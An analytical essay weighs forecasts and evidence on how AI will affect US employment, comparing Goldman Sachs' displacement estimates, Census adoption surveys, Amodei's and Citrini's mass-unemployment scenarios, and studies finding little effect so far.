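Briggs and Dong expect the economy to create enough jobs for the workers AI displaces, mainly because it did so with earlier technologies. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Goldman concludes from this that new occupations created by technology account for more than 85% of employment growth since then.

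About 160 million people work in the US, and 60% of them, or 96 million, work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. If those jobs account for 85% of employment growth since then, total employment has grown by about 113 million, and the occupations that already existed added only about 17 million.

Edwards cites some of Goldman's examples, including the more than 6 million Americans who work in computer occupations that didn't exist 30 to 40 years ago and another 8 to 9 million whose jobs depend on online shopping, the gig economy, video games or content creation. Briggs also counts about a million workers in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, which grew because people had more to spend.

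The unemployment forecast depends on whether displaced workers find new work within two years. The historical record is strong evidence that people find new kinds of work over a lifetime, but much weaker evidence that they do so that quickly. For example, a travel agent who loses a job at 50 does not benefit from an occupation that appears 20 years later.

Briggs's second argument is based on the ordinary turnover of jobs. He said on the podcast that creating jobs just 5% faster would be more than enough to reabsorb the displaced workers. Employers usually create 30 million jobs a year, so a 5% increase would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years, which matches the displacement forecast.

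Creating an extra 1.5 million jobs a year is harder than it sounds, because employers destroy almost as many jobs as they create. If AI destroyed another 1.5 million a year and job creation stayed the same, the usual net gain of about 1 million would become a loss of half a million. Briggs is counting on eight times as many extra jobs each year as the US economy added in 2025. But the economy may not need all 1.5 million, because some of the jobs that AI removes would have disappeared anyway and some displaced workers will retire.

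Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman, doubts that displaced office workers are well suited to the work most in demand. Much of it is either low-paid, such as cleaning, fast food and home healthcare, or technical, such as wiring buildings and repairing power lines. Tylenda expects growing electricity demand to require about 500,000 more workers by 2030.

How long the search takes determines how high unemployment goes. A rough formula is:

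number unemployed because of AI = workers displaced per year × average years out of work

If AI displaced 1.5 million workers each year and each took a year to find a new job, 1.5 million people, or about 0.9% of the labour force, would be unemployed because of AI at any time. If each took six months, the figure would be half that. PYMNTS reported that Briggs expected AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point at its peak if most displaced workers find new jobs within a year.

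To study the effects of past technologies, Goldman's economists followed more than 20,000 people in two generations and compared those who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology with those who lost jobs in more stable fields. The disrupted workers took about one month longer to find work, according to Fortune (2026), and the fall in their real earnings was more than 3% larger. Many moved down into more routine jobs that required less analysis.

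An extra month without work for 1.5 million people a year adds about 125,000 to the number unemployed, which raises the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The workers' lower pay does not affect the rate. Goldman can therefore be right that the rise in unemployment is temporary even if many of these workers never regain their old income.

### Whether past technologies are a guide

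The rule of 0.3 points is an average from decades in which technology mostly replaced routine work. Briggs and Dong, quoted by AEI, expect it to hold for AI "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production". AEI adds that the forecast is about AI that companies use for particular tasks, not a general system that can replace people everywhere. Anyone who thinks AI, unlike earlier technologies, will soon do nearly all work better than people has no reason to accept the rule.

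The past is less reassuring than Goldman's averages suggest. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who appeared on the same podcast as Briggs, said that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. In the 1950s and 1960s, new work appeared faster than machines removed the old. Since the late 1970s, the reverse has mostly been true, and the losses fell on people without a college degree, whose wages stagnated. A smaller share of the men in this group now has a job.

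Acemoglu expects AI to cause net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years. His forecast is gloomier than Goldman's, even though Goldman's figure is 9%, because Goldman counts everyone who leaves a job and assumes that almost all of them find another. A net loss of even 2% would mean more than 3 million fewer jobs, and Acemoglu expects larger losses in 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of helping them.

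Neil Thompson, also of MIT, was more optimistic than Briggs but less certain. Thompson said that previous waves of automation brought plenty of new work, but that AI processes information more like humans do, which is a reason to be "a little bit more worried". AI can attempt almost anything, but it sometimes makes mistakes, so somebody has to check its work. A company can build a spreadsheet into a process without such checks because it does very few things and gets them right every time. The need for checking makes AI more useful as a tool than as a replacement for workers.

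In Goldman's history of 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell mainly because more workers left or lost their jobs. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that the effects on workers so far had been weak hiring and not layoffs, which stood at 1% of payrolls in September. Either AI is affecting jobs differently from earlier technologies, or the weak hiring has other causes, or it is too early for the usual pattern to appear. Goldman's advice to watch AI-related layoffs as an early sign of displacement is sound only if AI follows the old pattern.

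Goldman's own checks show that the rule also varies with circumstances, since automation tends to eliminate more jobs when the economy is already slowing. A figure of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary year, but it is much less reliable for the most damaging year of the ten.

### How fast businesses adopt AI

The other uncertain assumption is that adoption takes about ten years, but adoption is at least measured often. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses with employees said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

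The Census Bureau has changed the question twice, so its figures don't form one series.

| What the question asked about | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence or SI" | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

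The 2023 figure and the 10% come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The figure jumped in November 2025 because the question changed, so that a company using AI only for marketing emails or bookkeeping could answer yes. Most of the rise from 10% to 25% in a year therefore reflects the new question rather than wider adoption. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the October 2026 change followed an executive order on the government's terminology. That change seems to have made little difference to the answers.

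Under the wording used from November 2025 to October 2026, adoption rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or about 8 points a year. At that rate, every business would be using AI in another nine years. That is close to Goldman's ten years, but the match is weak evidence, because adoption rarely follows a straight line and some businesses will never use AI.

Businesses' plans have so far predicted their AI adoption well. At the start of 2025, around 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched this. More than 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026, and adoption in late June was 21.7%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to use AI within the next six months. By October, adoption was slightly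 above 23%.

Adoption sped up during the year, rising by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Mei had warned in February that faster adoption would mean higher unemployment, but the unemployment rate fell. This is some evidence against a close short-run connection between adoption and unemployment, although the survey measures how many businesses use AI, not how much they use it.

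Other surveys give much higher numbers:

- *Weighting by employees.* *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32% of all employees. Willison's chart put adoption among businesses with 250 or more employees at about 41% in October 2026.
- *Asking workers.* About 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.
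- *Counting payments.* The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which provides company credit cards, so they probably describe Ramp's customers better than American business as a whole.
- *Asking executives.* Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

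The share weighted by employees is more useful for forecasting jobs than the headline 25%, which counts a corner shop and a bank with 50,000 staff as one business each. A large share of American workers already have employers that use AI, but few of those employers use it in a way that removes jobs. Goldman's 2025 survey of 100 of its own investment bankers found that 37% of their clients used AI and only 11% used it to reduce headcount, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025).

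The adoption rate is therefore a poor measure of how far the economy has come towards the 15%. If adoption by a quarter of businesses had produced a quarter of the gain, AI would already have raised productivity by almost 4%. But in April Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 0.1 percentage points to unemployment, which under the historical rule corresponds to a productivity gain of only about a third of 1%. Goldman agrees that adoption figures exaggerate progress. In an October note, it put the share of establishments that use AI in some regular work at 23%, and said that most had not yet built it into all the processes where it could help.

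Thompson attributes this gap to practical obstacles. An AI system that can do a task in principle still needs the right information. A medical office's system, for example, can't give useful advice without access to private patient records. The system must also be cheap enough to be worth running, which is more likely at a large company than a small one. Acemoglu thinks most employers are waiting for reliable products they can buy and use immediately, as they once bought office software. Programming is an exception, because programmers know how to instruct AI and correct its mistakes.

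Managers may also keep workers they could replace. Lichtenberg reported in November that the political writer Richard Hanania had listed eight reasons, including wanting someone to share the blame with and not wanting to feel guilty about cutting jobs. These are guesses about psychology, but companies don't dismiss people as soon as a machine can do their work.

In their outlook for 2027, published in mid-November, Goldman's economists now expect the larger effects of AI displacement to come later, after one more year of little hiring and few layoffs. A slow start would make the forecast milder only if the full effect also took longer to arrive. If productivity rises by 1.4% over the first three years, as the executives expect, and the full 15% gain still arrives within ten, productivity would have to rise by almost 2 points a year in the remaining seven. The simple calculation would then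 give a rise in unemployment of nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.45.

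## The view that AI will cause mass unemployment

In Goldman's worst published case, unemployment rises by 2.4 percentage points and then falls. Some people who build or study AI expect a much larger rise and doubt that it would reverse. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### Amodei's predictions

Amodei made his best-known prediction in a May interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said that within five years, and perhaps within one, AI could eliminate half of the entry-level jobs in white-collar work and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would be 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million when Mei wrote the February note.

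Losing half the entry-level jobs would probably not raise unemployment to 20%, the top of that range. Suppose half of the country's 160 million jobs are white-collar and a quarter of those are entry-level. If half of those entry-level jobs disappeared, and none of the 10 million workers found another job, unemployment would reach about 10%. To reach 20%, AI would have to put another 17 million people out of work, many of them experienced.

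One outcome Amodei considered was an economy that grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. According to Axios, employers would first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own. On this account, weak hiring for some entry-level jobs could be the first stage, though it may have other causes.

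Amodei's tone has changed several times since. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In May he sounded more hopeful and talked about AI multiplying what each worker can do. In June he was gloomier again. Business Today (2026) quoted him as writing that enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology".

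Some critics think Amodei exaggerates to advertise Anthropic's products. When he softened his remarks in May, some suspected he was now playing down the risk because frightening people had begun to hurt the company politically. The prediction could be right or wrong whatever his motives are.

The prediction's five years run until May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so the fastest version of the prediction has already failed. Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quoted that month, said "you have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point". This fairly describes the unemployment figures but is weaker evidence about 2030, because Amodei expected employers to make the change suddenly once AI was good enough.

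### When AI does 90% of a job

Amodei's hopeful remark in May was about jobs that AI can mostly do. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job." The 10% then expands to fill the working day, and each person gets about ten times as much done. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) traced the remark to two older ideas.

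One is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does a share p of a job, and a person still has to do the rest, then output per worker rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p)

The other idea is the Jevons paradox, Goldman's reason for thinking that extra demand can preserve jobs. The table applies both ideas to an occupation with 100 workers, on the assumption that AI's share of the work takes up none of their time.

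| Share of the work AI does | Output per worker | Workers needed for the same output | Workers needed for ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 times | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | No human limit | 0 | 0 |

If AI does 90% of the work in an occupation, everyone keeps their job only if customers buy ten times as much. That is conceivable for software but unlikely for tax returns. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the number of workers needed for the same output by another factor of ten. At 100%, extra demand creates no jobs in the occupation. The argument that lower prices protect jobs therefore depends on AI remaining limited, either in this occupation or in another where customers spend the money they save.

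Amodei added that AI was "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could strain the economy in unusual ways. Customers need time to find uses for a cheaper service, and workers need time to retrain. Many people could be out of work in the meantime, even if demand eventually grows tenfold.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, thinks AI is still far from the bottom row of the table. In July 2026 he wrote that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. But he accepted that if AI begins to automate innovation itself, something like the outcome Amodei fears is possible under standard economic models. He and Amodei differ mainly over how soon that could happen.

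### The Citrini scenario

Amodei has said little about how job losses would spread through the rest of the economy. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", gives a detailed account. Citrini wrote it as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. The authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction". The crisis comes from a loop:

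1. AI improves, and companies lay off office workers.
2. Those workers spend less, and so do colleagues who fear they will be next.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and profits.
4. To protect their profits, these companies buy more AI and lay off more people.
5. AI gets better and cheaper, and the loop starts again.

In most recessions, companies also cut back on new technology, which would slow such a loop. Citrini answers that companies would pay for AI out of their wage bill. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI spending has quadrupled, but its combined spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

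Citrini also argues that losing white-collar jobs reduces US consumer spending unusually sharply, because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of it. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Savings delay the cuts for two or three quarters. Then a product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her pushes down existing drivers' pay. Finally, mortgages and loans to software companies run into trouble, because lenders had assumed that the borrowers' incomes would continue.

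#### The market's reaction

The essay came out on Sunday 22 February 2026, and share prices fell the next day. According to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, and shares fell 6.6% at the delivery company DoorDash, 9% at the investment firm KKR and nearly 13% at IBM. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first AI sell-off "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

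Citrini's essay probably explains part of the fall in share prices. IBM's fall had another likely cause, Anthropic's announcement about old COBOL programs. The falls at DoorDash and KKR are better evidence that investors were reacting to the essay, because it names both companies as victims. But falling share prices show only that investors were worried, and are not evidence that the loop would work.

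#### Whether the loop would keep going

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm argued that Citrini had ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole.

Citrini asserts that the loop has "no natural brake". The main macroeconomic problem is that it never estimates how many further layoffs each round of layoffs causes. Total layoffs grow without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. If every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause another 50, those 50 cause 25 more, and so on, so an initial 100 layoffs lead to a total of 200. If every 100 cause another 90, the total is 1,000.

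Several things could slow this process. One is that the money companies save on wages goes to others, who spend some of it. In Citrini's example, the company saves $30 million on employees. Half goes to AI suppliers, who spend some of it on buildings, equipment and staff. The other half goes to shareholders as profit, or to customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only to the extent that these recipients save more of the money than the laid-off workers would have. Shareholders are richer on average, so they would probably save more of it, but not all.

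Falling prices would also limit job losses. In Citrini's scenario, AI agents find cheaper insurance, avoid card fees and cut the commission of a home buyer's estate agent from at least 2.5% to under 1%, which saves more than $6,000 on a $400,000 house. Citrini counts the income that estate agents and card companies lose, but gives little weight to what their customers could do with the savings.

The scenario also depends on companies adopting AI very quickly. Its first wave of layoffs begins in early 2026, and new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 a week in the third quarter of 2027. Actual layoffs stayed low throughout 2026, so the first step of the loop is behind the scenario's schedule. In early November, new claims averaged 195,000 a week, which Goldman called the lowest level on record. The low unemployment rate is weaker evidence against Citrini, because the scenario's rate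 also hardly changes before the end of 2026.

Governments and central banks can respond too. When unemployment rises, the Federal Reserve usually cuts interest rates so that people and companies borrow and spend more, and the government pays more in benefits. Citrini replies that a Claude agent can still do the $180,000 manager's work for $200 a month after a rate cut. That is a good point about the manager's job, but if lower rates or government payments keep people buying, companies don't lose the sales that push them into the next round of layoffs.

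Citrini assumes that the government acts too slowly. In its scenario, federal revenue runs 12% below forecast while politicians argue about a tax on AI computing. Citrini acknowledges that the government accepted deficits of 15% during the pandemic. A slow response is plausible, since an economist interviewed by Platformer rejected the idea of a jobs apocalypse but called the United States woefully unprepared for mass unemployment. However, this is a prediction about Congress and doesn't follow from anything about AI.

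Of these brakes, only slow adoption requires AI to remain limited. Even if AI could do almost any job, government payments could keep people spending. But companies might then use AI to produce everything people buy, without hiring anyone.

### If people no longer have an advantage

That possibility is a stronger argument for mass unemployment than Citrini's loop, since it needs no financial crisis and no mistake by the government. Goldman's rule, by which the rise in unemployment fades within two years, holds only while people keep an advantage over machines in some kinds of work. The argument against relying on it goes like this:

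1. Displaced workers find new jobs because there is other work that they can do better or more cheaply than machines.
2. Each earlier technology could do only a few kinds of work, so there was always something else.
3. AI that matches experts at nearly all tasks, at lower cost, could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.
4. Displaced workers would then not be reabsorbed, and each year's losses would add to those of the year before.

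Goldman points out that most Americans work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. This supports the second step but doesn't rebut the third. Citrini replies that every one of those new jobs "required a human to perform it". AI could learn a new occupation as soon as it appeared, perhaps faster than people could retrain for it.

#### Comparative advantage

Economists argue that people can still have work even if AI is better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A task should go to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it. Suppose an AI computer can produce 100 reports or answer 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can produce one report or answer one call. Each call the computer answers means ten fewer reports, compared with one fewer if the person answers it. As long as computers are scarce, it makes sense to use them for reports and leave the calls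 to people.

So there would still be work, but the reply doesn't address how well it would pay. If computer time costs $50 an hour and answering a call uses $5 of it, nobody will pay a person more than $5 to answer that call, even if it takes the person an hour. If computer time falls to $5 an hour, the limit falls to 50 cents. By Citrini's figures, an agent that costs $2,400 a year replaces a product manager who costs $180,000. The manager could keep her job by accepting $2,400 a year, which is too little to live on.

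The official definition of unemployment excludes people who refuse such wages and stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate could stay well below 20% even if few people earned a living from work. Amodei's January warning is easier to defend because it covered very low pay as well as unemployment. Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments also watch wages, the share of people in the labour force and labour's share of national income.

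#### Work that people might keep

Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it, but Amodei doubts there is enough of it. CXM.world's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Discusses Customer Service Among AI Risks* quotes him as writing that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist, and that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her care providers during a difficult pregnancy. He accepted that a human touch matters for some tasks, but was "not sure how many" when nearly everyone needs a job. These anecdotes don't settle the question, but chess supports his doubt about the number of jobs. Few people make a living at it, even though people still pay to watch human players, who have been worse than computers for decades.

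Physical work is a more substantial exception. AI that could do every office job would still leave work for nurses, plumbers and builders, at least until robots could do those jobs too. Citrini puts white-collar workers at half of US employment, or about 80 million people. The other half couldn't absorb most of them quickly, and those who moved there would push wages down. This reply also depends on AI remaining limited, here to work done on a computer.

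### How soon this could happen

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks such AI could be very close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028.

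The first forecast matters for jobs because AI that does AI research would speed up progress towards the second. The group's main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

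A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that the group's model had been badly wrong. METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the usual pace. Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods that don't all depend on METR, and most of these give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the automated AI researcher. Even if those dates are a few years too early, most of Goldman's ten-year adoption period would come after people had lost the advantage that its rule assumes.

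Such AI could exist without being used everywhere. Only a quarter of US businesses reported using any AI in November 2026. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to change office work the way cranes changed construction, where people still put up skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel. Like Thompson, he thinks people will need to check AI's work. That reply depends on AI continuing to make mistakes that people are better at catching. If AI becomes better than people at checking, paying people to do it would add little.

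Other causes of delay would remain however capable AI became. Companies have contracts to honour, some laws require a licensed person to sign off on work, and there may not be enough computers to do 80 million people's jobs at once. These delays could easily keep unemployment low for years, but they wouldn't create new jobs for the workers AI eventually displaced.

Anthropic has proposed policies for this possibility. In June 2026, it wrote that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, retraining and help with finding jobs "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium". At around 10% unemployment, it would support rules that limit how fast companies replace workers, provided that they apply to every company. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the aim would shift towards replacing lost income, perhaps with a universal basic income and new taxes on AI. Those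 measures could work however capable AI became, but they would mostly support people without jobs rather than bring the jobs back.

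## The view that AI has barely affected jobs so far

Many economists think AI has hardly changed the job market yet, though few say it never will. They think most of the job losses people blame on AI have other causes. The best-known studies on this side of the argument are probably those of the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale run by Martha Gimbel. She accepts that people could lose their jobs to AI in five years, but told Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, that "it's not helpful to declare that it's here before it's here".

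In September, several analysts read the employment figures as showing that AI had barely affected jobs so far, according to Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026). One of them, the economist Noah Smith, expects AI to make some occupations obsolete eventually but finds it "extremely hard" to identify any so far.

### Three studies of the whole economy

The Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations, meaning the share of all workers in each kind of job. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in jobs that AI can do should shrink. Dave Friedman, a newsletter writer who doubts the method, explains that the researchers built a dissimilarity index from the government's monthly household survey. The standard index of this kind is

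D = ½ × Σ |s₁ − s₀|

where s₀ is an occupation's share of all workers at the start, s₁ is its share now, and the sum covers every occupation. The formula halves the sum because a worker who changes occupation alters two shares. If a town with 10 clerks and 90 nurses becomes one with 7 clerks and 93 nurses, D is 3%, the share of workers who would have to switch to restore the old mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by Gimbel's co-authors, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and people from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. In its latest update, on 14 October 2026,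 the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Stephen Juneau, an economist at Bank of America, compared industries instead of occupations and reported in August 2026 that employment in those most exposed to AI had been roughly flat since ChatGPT's launch, while employment in the least exposed had grown by about 2%. But across all 206 individual industries, exposure and job growth had almost no correlation, according to Zhao. Hours worked had no clear link with exposure either, so companies did not seem to be cutting shifts instead of staff. Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm* quotes Juneau's explanation that "AI replaces tasks not occupations".

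Juneau also compared AI use with the demand for workers, which he measured as filled jobs plus vacancies. For the first half of 2026, Zhao gives these results:

| Sector | Businesses using AI | Change in demand for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 42.1% | −1.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.7% | +1.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 34.8% | −1.1% |
| Education | 34.6% | About 0 |
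| Manufacturing | 17.9% | About 0 |
| Construction | 12.3% | +0.9% |

Juneau saw no clear straight-line relationship. The correlation across these six sectors is about −0.5, which could easily be due to chance with so few sectors. Professional services is a good counterexample to the idea that AI use always reduces demand for workers, but the overall result depends heavily on that one sector. Without it, the correlation would be nearly −0.9.

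In March, Goldman's economists called the correlation between AI adoption and broad labour market outcomes insignificant. But in the December edition of their tracker, Lichtenberg reported, Dong and Briggs found a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption in a subsector and weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing, as well as higher unemployment. This is the most direct challenge to Juneau's result, though a significant correlation doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

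Oxford Economics published the third study, *US AI Tracker* (2026), the day before Mei's note. It acknowledged that unemployment was rising faster in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers, but attributed most of the rise to more people looking for work in those occupations and only a small part to AI-driven layoffs.

Unemployment can rise in an occupation even when it isn't losing jobs. Suppose 960 programmers have jobs and 40 are looking for work, an unemployment rate of 4%. Thirty graduates then arrive, and ten of them find work. Employment has grown to 970, but 60 people are now looking, so the unemployment rate has risen to 5.8%. Someone who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that programming was losing jobs. Oxford's explanation doesn't rule out an effect from AI, however, because employers might have hired all thirty graduates without AI.

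### How small an effect these studies could find

The Budget Lab researchers say their method would clearly detect a house burning down but could miss "a small fire starting on the stove". Goldman's estimate for 2025 is small enough that the method could miss it. At the top of Mei's range, AI removed 120,000 jobs in the year, or 0.07% of the roughly 163 million people in work. If all of those workers had moved to other occupations, the dissimilarity index would have risen by only 0.07 points.

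Sampling error alone can produce a change that big. Suppose that the household survey reaches 50,000 people with jobs, and that 1% of them work in some occupation. The standard error of that share, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 50,000) = 0.044 percentage points

A single month's error for one medium-sized occupation is therefore more than half as large as AI's whole effect for the year. Averaging over many months reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Errors in different occupations also don't cancel out, because the index adds up absolute differences.

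Juneau's comparison may have picked up a job loss as large as Goldman's estimate. Zhao doesn't give the size of the most exposed group, but if it held a fifth of the country's roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, the 2% gap in growth would come to 540,000 jobs, or about 12,000 for each of the 44 months between ChatGPT's launch and July 2026. That is close to the 11,000 a month that Dong and Briggs estimated in May. This rough calculation suggests that Bank of America and Goldman may be looking at the same shortfall and disagreeing about its cause. Another possible cause is that exposed industries hired too many people after 2019 and have been absorbing them since. The lack of a correlation across 206 industries is evidence against AI as the cause, but a few large industries could produce the gap between the groups without a pattern across the rest.

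Oxford's published summary does not state the smallest effect its analysis could detect. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no significant difference in unemployment between workers with more and less exposure to AI. They wrote that they could detect an extra rise as small as about one percentage point among exposed workers. If those workers are the most exposed quarter of the labour force, one point is about 425,000 people. At 10,000 job losses a month, it would take three and a half years to reach that number, even if nobody who lost a job found another.

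Poor exposure scores make small effects even harder to find. If a score puts some safe industries in the exposed group and some threatened ones outside it, the two groups look more alike than they are. Juneau used an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, exposure measures still disagree, and several clerical occupations have high potential exposure but little current use of AI. The same review notes other differences between exposed occupations and the rest, such as how easily people can do the work remotely and how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. These differences could hide an effect of AI or create the appearance of one.

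The three studies are strong evidence that nothing like Amodei's 10% to 20% unemployment has begun, but none of them is good evidence against a loss of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month.

### Changes that don't appear in job counts

Friedman objects that the tools can't detect the change because it happens inside jobs. An accountant who now spends the day checking an AI system's work is still an accountant in the government's statistics. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, supports this point. It attributed 90% of the past year's change in work activities to change within jobs. But this doesn't contradict the Budget Lab, which asked whether people were losing their occupations. In a Bank of America paper, *Adaptability is the new job security*, Huskey and Cook (2026) likewise concluded that AI was reshaping jobs more than replacing them.

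AI may also have affected pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment in the most exposed occupations, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. For most of these workers, that loss would matter much more than a 0.1-point rise in unemployment.

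This finding warrants some caution. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, and the best-paid workers had no significant loss. Pay for low-wage work rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal.

### Why the effect might stay small

Neil Thompson expects slow change because AI systems often lack the information they need or cost too much to run. Suppose that AI could do 60% of the tasks in an office, that the company can supply the information for half of those, and that AI is cheaper for half of what remains. It would then automate

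60% × 50% × 50% = 15% of tasks

If AI improves enough to do 90% of the tasks, the result rises only to 22.5%. AI can therefore progress rapidly while employment changes slowly. Thompson adds that many minor tasks will take a long time to automate or never be worth automating. Companies never automated most of the routine work that seemed suitable for computers in the 1980s.

This argument is weakened because better AI also reduces both obstacles. A more capable agent can find some of the information itself, and cheaper models make more tasks worth automating. If both 50% figures rose to 80%, the office would automate 58% of its tasks instead of 22.5%.

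Thompson said on Goldman Sachs' podcast that it was too early to know whether to expect a lot of unemployment. His lab's research suggests that AI's abilities arrive like a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, so workers and employers can see which tasks are next. He acknowledged that this doesn't protect anyone if the change is fast.

Daron Acemoglu is more willing to give a number, a net loss of less than 2% to 4% of jobs within five years. He thinks the most vulnerable work is routine office work, such as customer service and back-office tasks, which he says employs 8 or 9 million Americans. Three other kinds of work would need further changes before AI could take them over:

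- Physical tasks, about half of all work, would need advances in robots.
- Middle managers' work depends on judgment, so it would need better agents and applications built on them.
- Jobs with a lot of social contact would need better models, and also customers who are willing to deal with a machine.

Acemoglu's estimate is small only by comparison with Amodei's. A loss of 2%, or about 3.2 million jobs, would equal more than a third of all the customer service and back-office jobs he counts. Spread over five years, it would be 53,000 jobs a month, at least five times Mei's figure for 2025. Acemoglu expected somewhat more layoffs or slower hiring in exposed jobs as early as 2027. He therefore supports the claim that AI has had little effect on jobs so far, but not the claim that this will continue.

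The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their broader theory "AI as a normal technology". They argue that AI will spread over decades, because companies must reorganise their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they gain much from it. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. The Budget Lab's researchers say their results resemble this account more than forecasts of a sudden takeoff. They point out that computers and the internet also took decades to have their full effect at work.

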